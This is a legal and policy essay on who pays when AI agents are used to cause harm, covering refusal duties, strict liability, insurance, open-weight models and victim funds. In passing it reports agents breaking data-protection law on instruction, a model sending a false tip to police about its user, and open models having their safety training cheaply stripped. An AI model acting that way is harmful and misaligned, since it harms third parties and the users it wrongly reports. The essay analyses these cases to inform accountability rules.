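Writing a rule does not guarantee that the agent will follow it, either. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests that put agents in a simulated business, with email, customer records and a telephone. Each agent received an instruction that would ordinarily be fine but in context required it to break EU law on AI or data protection. The article concludes that neither instructions, nor statutes, nor the provider's own policy "binds behavior". The scenarios were adversarial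 and other AI models judged the results, so the tests do not show how often agents break these laws in ordinary work.

I would let developers decide whether their agents write letters like the son's, and they should publish their rules so that customers can compare them. If a legislature thinks such lies are intolerable, it can ban them for people too. If it banned them only for agents, the son could lawfully write by hand what his agent must refuse to write. There is good reason for a rule aimed specifically at agents when automation makes a small wrong much worse. For example, one lapsed booking is a nuisance, but 500 at once could ruin a restaurant's evening.

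### Censors and informers

Critics of refusal duties fear that such duties would make software police its owner. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) list "perfect enforcement" among the risks that scholars discussed. People put up with many laws partly because nobody enforces them fully. A driver rushing an injured child to hospital can break the speed limit and explain later, but could not do so in a car that could not exceed it. The concern has a basis, since O'Keefe and colleagues count easier enforcement of public law among the benefits of their proposal.

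The best reply is to keep the duty narrow. A duty to refuse acts such as extorting teenagers or logging in with stolen passwords would restrict little that people need to do, and an agent could still accept some legal risk in minor matters. A narrow duty also answers much of the worry about censorship, since refusing to delete a competitor's bookings doesn't restrict anyone's speech. A duty to refuse to write anything unlawful would be far more intrusive because the agent would have to decide, for instance, whether an accusation against a politician was true before its user could publish it.

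Refusing is also different from reporting the user. An employee who won't hack a competitor doesn't have to call the police, and a law-following agent, as O'Keefe and colleagues define it, only has to refuse. Lawmakers should treat refusing and reporting separately, because an innocent user has much more to fear from a false tip to the police, like the one Anthropic's models sent, than from a mistaken refusal.

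### Version B under each approach

In version B, the owner says "by any means" but never orders a break-in, so an agent that refused only illegal orders might not refuse. The duty to refuse illegal means is more useful here. A law-following agent could suggest lower prices or better advertising, but it would not break into the reservation system.

If the agent breaks in anyway, the three approaches lead a court to different questions:

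| Approach | Question for the court | Likely civil result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual duty | Did the agent breach its own duty while doing the owner's job? | Yes, and the owner pays if lawmakers have extended vicarious liability to agents |
| Fictive duty | Would a human employee who did this have acted unlawfully? | Yes, and the owner pays if lawmakers have made a hypothetical wrong enough |
| Objective standards | Did the owner and the companies behave reasonably? | The owner probably did not, and the companies' position depends on their safeguards |

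Under either kind of duty, it would be enough that the break-in was a way of doing the job, as the obstruction was in the London bus case. The rival would not have to prove that the owner had thought of hacking.

Unless the court presumed that the break-in was intentional, the rival could struggle to recover under objective standards, because courts are reluctant to compensate financial harm caused by carelessness. Ayres and Balkin's treatment of defamation suggests a solution. They would treat a user who asks for damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, as having the state of mind that defamation law requires. An owner who wants a rival's tables empty, whether or not the method is legal, has much the same state of mind.

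None of the three approaches establishes the criminal intent that a hacking prosecution requires, because the agent's breach doesn't show what the owner intended. A ban on knowingly using a "henchman", an agent that never refuses, would be easier to enforce. If the owner chose the agent because its seller promised it would never refuse, a prosecutor could prove that without proving that the owner ever thought of a break-in.

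## Which victims are left without a remedy, and would strict liability help?

Victims are most likely to go unpaid when the user who attacked them has no money, is anonymous or lives beyond the reach of the courts. They have a good claim against that user but can't collect on it. Making developers strictly liable would get many of these victims paid, though it would do little for someone attacked with a model that nobody can trace. Some strict liability bills also exclude deliberate misuse.

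### Users who can't pay or can't be found

Suppose a man has an AI agent trick a pensioner out of $60,000 and then gambles the money away. A court orders him to repay her, but he is "judgment-proof", meaning he owns too little to pay. Arnold (2023) warned in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that victims will get nothing if they can sue only "small, hostile actors with limited funds". Public schemes for victims of crime mostly cover violence, so the pensioner needs a defendant with money. However, a negligence claim against the agent's developer would probably fail because her loss is purely financial.

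A victim may also have no remedy when the user is anonymous. Suppose someone opens an account under a false name and has an agent post a woman's home address on hundreds of websites. In the United States, she can sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the deployer for the account details. English courts can order similar disclosure from a company innocently caught up in someone else's wrong, under Norwich Pharmacal, a 1973 House of Lords decision. Neither procedure helps if the deployer has only the false name and a prepaid card number.

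Customer checks would help her more. Banks already verify their customers' identities, and deployers could do the same, at least for the functions criminals want most, such as sending bulk messages or probing other people's computers. Functions such as holiday planning could remain open to anyone without identification. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiered access of this kind. Checks have drawbacks, since a dissident or a battered wife may have good reasons for anonymity, and a determined criminal can use a stolen identity.

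If the user is abroad, a victim may win a judgment that the courts there will not enforce. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible. For now, the victim is most likely to collect if the user has assets in a country that will enforce the judgment.

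### A model with its refusals removed

A dismissed employee downloads an open-weight model, strips out its refusals and has it delete his old firm's client files. He runs it on his own computer, so there is no deployer to sue and no company with a record of what he did.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers can't trace a particular misuse to its source, and that users can remove any labels built into the model.

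The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many users will lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, which limits the danger. The largest open-weight models also need expertise and expensive hardware that most disgruntled employees don't have.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models is misdirected, because researchers have also removed safeguards from closed models using retraining services sold by the models' developers. The paper would instead rely partly on the European Union's product liability directive, which can reach businesses that deploy altered models. This works well when a company sells the altered model, but it doesn't help when an employee alters one for his own use, and the firm's only realistic claim is against him. If he had downloaded a version from which someone else had deliberately removed the safeguards, that person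 would be a fairer target than the original developer, but people who publish such versions often use pseudonyms.

### A fraud that no company sees whole

Suppose a fraudster targets the customers of a local builder and divides the work among agents from four companies. One agent collects the names of homeowners with building permits, another writes polite payment reminders, and a third sets up a website resembling the builder's. The fourth answers the homeowners' calls and reads out the fraudster's bank details, and the homeowners lose $300,000.

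The fraudster is guilty of the whole crime but has disappeared. Each company can plausibly say that its agent was doing ordinary office work. A homeowner would struggle to prove that any company was careless, and none knew enough to be an accomplice.

Identifying agents could help link the separate parts of the scheme. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and record on whose behalf the agent is acting. Users should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. If all four agents had had identities traceable to the fraudster, investigators could have reconstructed the scheme much faster.

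They would still have reconstructed it only after the theft. To prevent the theft, the companies would have had to share customer information, which raises privacy concerns. IMDA also acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when one agent acts for several people or creates other agents. Some businesses avoid the problem by keeping agents apart. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines the agents in each supplier's software to that supplier's own system by default.

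The framework's more basic limitation in dealing with crime is that fraudsters will not choose to follow it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as guidance for deploying agents responsibly, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework would help if a marketing manager misused a company's agent, because the company could see who gave the order. Identification would work better against criminals if websites and banks turned away agents without a verified identity, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser can pass for a person.

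Arnold recommends joint and several liability, which would spare the homeowners from working out each company's share of the $300,000. But this helps them only if at least one company is liable, and perhaps none is under negligence law.

### When the records are gone

A consultant learns in June that an agent sent her clients false accusations about her in January. She suspects her former business partner. He has wiped his computer, and the deployer deletes its records after 30 days. She can prove what the messages said and what business she lost, but not who told the agent to send them.

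The best available answer is a duty to keep records, which Yao would make part of a developer's duty of care. IMDA treats logging as one of an agent's basic components. Its case study of Dayos, an automation company, gives a small-scale example. The agent that handles routine IT requests saves the reasoning behind every action, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.

A deployer that keeps everything also keeps details of its customers' illnesses, quarrels and business plans. Lawmakers could reduce the intrusion by requiring companies to keep records of outward actions, such as messages sent, payments made and accounts entered, for much longer than the conversations behind them. The consultant could then use the action record to identify the account that attacked her. But she might still need the conversation to prove what her former partner intended, and he would have more reason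 to delete that than the action record.

Under strict liability, the victim would not need to show why the agent obeyed or what a careful developer would have done, but she would still have to show whose agent it was.

### Insurance that excludes the harm

Liability insurance normally pays victims when the person responsible can't. But standard policies exclude harm that the insured person intended, and California law forbids insurers to cover wilful acts. These limits make sense because nobody should be able to insure against the cost of their own crimes, but they mean the restaurant owner's insurer pays nothing towards the rival's $40,000.

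Compulsory car insurance offers a way to compensate victims of deliberate harm. In Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau (1964), an uninsured driver deliberately drove off with a security officer clinging to his van. The English Court of Appeal held that the Bureau, which insurers fund, had to compensate the officer, even though the driver could not have claimed on a policy for his own crime. A compulsory insurance scheme for AI agents could likewise pay the victim and then seek to recover the money from the user.

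Companies' insurance cover is also becoming less certain. Jones Day (2026) reports that Verisk, which writes standard policy forms used by much of the American insurance industry, has introduced an optional exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" in general business liability policies. The insurer Berkley has introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, this exclusion applies to policies for directors, professional errors and people who manage others' money. A small deployer with such an exclusion could lose a negligence case and have no money to pay the victim.

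Other insurers may charge more for the risk instead of excluding it. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Munich Re and several start-ups sell separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million. It compares this with cybersecurity coverage, which insurers removed from ordinary policies and then sold separately.

Victims can also insure themselves. Jones Day thinks that cyber or property policies may cover business interruptions involving AI, so the rival might recover the $40,000 fastest by claiming on its own policy. Few pensioners have similar cover. Insurance that victims buy also gives the developer no reason to prevent the harm unless the insurer can sue the developer afterwards.

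Governments could require companies to carry liability insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when this would reduce harm as well as pay for it. Insurers can charge riskier companies more, inspect them and refuse to cover those with poor safeguards. But a company has less reason to be careful once an insurer covers its losses, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

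Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours requiring insurance only for the catastrophic risks of a few large developers, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. Trout expects less benefit from requiring it for small risks, partly because market pressure already makes companies careful about them. That argument is weaker for the rival and the pensioner, who are not the developer's customers and so can't respond by switching to a competitor.

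### A hundred criminals and one safeguard

An invented example shows what strict liability would add. Each year, a hundred users of an agent each cause $200,000 of harm, or $20 million in all. Each user can pay only $10,000. The developer could add a safeguard that costs $3 million a year and stops 60 of these users, preventing $12 million of harm.

| Who is liable | Does it pay to add the safeguard? | Harm each year | Cost to the developer | Loss left with victims |
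|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | No | $20 million | Nothing | $19 million |
| Users, and the developer if negligent | Yes, if courts can see that it was reasonable | $8 million | $3 million | $7.6 million |
| Users, and the developer regardless of fault | Yes | $8 million | $11 million, less up to $0.4 million recovered from users | Nothing |

If only users are liable, victims recover $1 million and the developer has no financial reason to spend $3 million. This is roughly how US law works today when the harm is purely financial.

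Under negligence law, leaving out the safeguard is careless because the safeguard costs $3 million and prevents $12 million of harm. Each victim would have to show that it would probably have stopped their attacker. Since it stops 60 of the 100 users, all the victims might succeed unless the evidence distinguished one attacker from another, and the developer could owe the whole $20 million. Adding the safeguard is much cheaper. The remaining 40 users then do $8 million of harm, but the developer owes nothing for it because it has been careful.

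Strict liability makes the developer pay that $8 million as well. The safeguard and the amount of harm are the same as under negligence law, so in this example its only advantage over negligence law applied by a well-informed court is that victims are compensated. The argument that strict liability also prevents more harm depends on which facts courts miss.

Courts could overlook precautions that are worth their cost. For example, the developer's engineers might know that the safeguard would stop 60 users, while the victims can prove only that it would stop 10. The court would then compare a cost of $3 million with a benefit of $2 million and find that the developer had taken reasonable care. Similarly, $2 million of research might produce a new technique that would stop another 15 users and prevent $3 million of harm. No court would call a company negligent for not using a technique nobody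 had invented, but a strictly liable developer would save $1 million by inventing it.

### The case for charging developers

Weil starts from the same point, that developers create risks that fall on other people. Economists' standard response is to make whoever creates a cost bear it. Strict liability would do so without asking a jury to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. Weil also argues that only strict liability rewards companies for finding new safety measures, since negligence law requires little beyond established ones.

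The law already imposes strict liability for a few dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Krook prefers a comparison with chemical manufacturers, who can be liable without fault when chemicals get into rivers. According to Roll Call, Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, but a rule limited to serious injury and death would not cover the pensioner.

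A developer can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. No company could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the prospect of being sued for one deters little more than the prospect of bankruptcy. Weil would therefore award punitive damages for near misses, where an AI system causes a smaller harm but could have caused a catastrophe. For example, suppose a badly behaved AI system running a drug trial injures 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. If releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Divided among the victims, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil accepts that courts normally require malice or recklessness for such awards and that the probability would be very hard to estimate.

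Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance in amounts that rise with their models' dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then have to judge the risk before release, and a developer could not release the model unless it found affordable cover or raised enough capital to do without it.

### Should blameless companies pay for criminals?

The comparison with dynamite is weakest for deliberate misuse. In Rickards v Lothian (1913), someone deliberately blocked a washbasin in an office building and left the tap running, and the flood ruined a tenant's stock. The Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, refused to hold the man who controlled the building strictly liable, partly because a stranger's malice had caused the damage. A developer whose customer sabotages a restaurant could argue for the same exemption from strict liability.

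Krook's comparison with pollution is stronger. In Empress Car v National Rivers Authority (1998), somebody, possibly a stranger, opened the tap on a company's diesel tank, and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution because vandalism is an ordinary fact of life. Hacking and fraud are likewise ordinary for a company that sells a powerful agent to millions of people.

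Fairness to victims matters as well. Even after the developer in the example adds its safeguard, victims lose $7.6 million that the criminals can't repay, and somebody innocent must bear that loss. The developer earns money from the service and can spread the cost over its customers, which a pensioner who has lost her savings can't do. British regulators accepted similar reasoning for banks. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, people tricked into sending money to fraudsters can generally get up to £85,000 back from the banks involved, even if the banks did nothing wrong.

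### Would useful agents disappear?

If the example's developer has 100,000 customers, it could cover the remaining $8 million by charging each of them another $80 a year. If a customer won't pay the extra $80, the agent is worth less to them than the harm that comes with it. Weil argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the benefits.

This reply assumes that customers receive most of the benefit. An agent that finds security flaws also protects people who never pay for it, and a developer facing strict liability might drop that function. Weil would reward such benefits with grants or tax credits. This approach is sound in principle, but governments are unlikely to notice every useful function that a company removes. Developers might also make their agents refuse all security testing, and a small testing firm would then lose its best tool.

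*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) doubts strict liability for other reasons. It notes that tort law has moved away from liability without fault in most contexts, and it considers private insurance a more efficient way to deal with unexpected losses. It still regards strict liability as workable for physical injuries. Insurance that victims buy themselves would compensate some of them, but it would give the developer no reason to add the $3 million safeguard.

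### Would open models survive?

A company that gives a model away can't charge each customer $80, close an abuser's account or identify who should reimburse it. Under strict liability, it might stop publishing models. Researchers and small businesses would then lose models that they can inspect and run cheaply, while criminals would keep the copies they already have. In 2024, the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open models, though it wanted the government to be able to act if the risks grew.

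Arnold suggests strict liability for harm from the malicious use of published or stolen models, but warns that if developers were liable only for stolen models, they could avoid liability by publishing their models, since a public model can't be stolen. Arnold would soften the rule by letting developers apply for a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet set conditions, or by limiting liability to the largest developers.

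The second limit would protect a university laboratory, and a small publisher probably could not have paid anyway. It would also leave the dismissed employee's old firm with nothing if he had used a small developer's model. Even if the rule covered every developer, the firm would have to find out which model he had used, and the only record might be on his computer.

### Who would be less careful?

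Strict liability could make honest users careless if they expected the developer to pay. An employer might supervise its staff less closely, for example. The effect on criminals should be small, because someone who does $200,000 of harm and can pay only $10,000 already escapes 95% of the cost. Prison deters criminals more than damages do, and they could still be prosecuted if the developer compensated the victim.

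Potential victims might also take fewer precautions. A restaurant that expected full compensation from a wealthy developer would have less reason to change a password after a cook resigned. Courts can address this by reducing the award to a careless victim, as they do in ordinary negligence cases. Fraud is harder to control. Two friends could stage an attack in which one orders the agent to wreck the other's business and the other claims $200,000 from the developer. Insurers have long dealt with staged car crashes, so the problem is manageable, but investigating suspicious claims would delay payment to real victims.

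### What the proposed laws would cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers deliberate misuse, since one of its examples is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. A developer that publishes a model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any later version for five years.

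The example's $20 million is a fiftieth of the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage. Harm that accumulates over 12 months can count, so 5,000 such users in a year could reach the threshold. But the losses would have to be property damage, and neither the rival's cancelled bookings nor the pensioner's savings seem to qualify. The bill would not displace existing claims, so both victims would still have to rely on current law.

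Legislators in Rhode Island have proposed strict liability for much smaller harms, but not for deliberate misuse. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would make developers of very large models pay for injuries to people other than the user, with the AI's conduct judged as if a human had done it. This would apply only if the user neither intended the conduct nor could have anticipated it. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, said the proposal "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI", according to What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site.

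The bill would therefore not help the rival in version A, where the owner ordered the cancellations. Nor would it make the developer liable in version B, because an owner who orders empty tables "by any means" could reasonably have anticipated a break-in. It could help in version C. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would drop the size threshold but exclude conduct that resulted from the user's negligence. The rival would then lose its strict liability claim against the developer because of the owner's carelessness, even if the owner had no money.

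The 2026 bill would also give developers a complete defence, even against existing claims, if the AI met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. An agent that uses a stolen password would not meet that standard. But where the defence did apply, it could leave a victim worse off than without the bill.

Congress could still choose a broader rule. The draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care, though it is unclear whether it covers crimes that users tell an agent to commit.

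### Between fault and strict liability

One compromise is to make the developer pay first and recover what it can from the user. In the example, the developer would get back at most $400,000 of its $8 million, so the right of recovery would hardly change its costs. It would matter far more if the user were a solvent business, such as a restaurant owner who could have paid the rival's $40,000. It would also give developers a reason to check their customers' identities and keep records, because they can't recover money from users they can't identify.

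Lawmakers could build on that incentive by making a developer strictly liable only if it fails to produce the user's verified identity and a usable record of what the agent did. The woman whose address appeared on hundreds of websites could then sue either the identified attacker or the developer. This would not help the pensioner, whose attacker is known but has no money, and it would pressure companies to collect more personal data than they need.

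*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two further options. Governments could offer companies immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, or set up a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. With immunity alone, a developer in the example could qualify by adding the $3 million safeguard, and the victims would still be short by $7.6 million.

A fund could cover that shortfall. If the developer's 100,000 customers financed it, each would pay $76 a year, the same as under strict liability once the developer had recovered what it could from the criminals. But if every company paid the same levy per customer, the developer would have less incentive to prevent crimes than under strict liability, because stopping another 15 criminals would save its competitors nearly as much as itself. To preserve that incentive, the fund would have to charge companies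 with worse records more, as car insurers do with drivers.

A fund is also the only one of these designs that could pay the firm whose files a dismissed employee deleted with an untraceable model. The money would have to come from taxpayers or from companies that had nothing to do with that model. Honest motorists already pay for the harm done by hit-and-run drivers in this way. But in those cases it is clear that a car was involved, whereas the firm might be unable to prove that its attacker used an AI agent.
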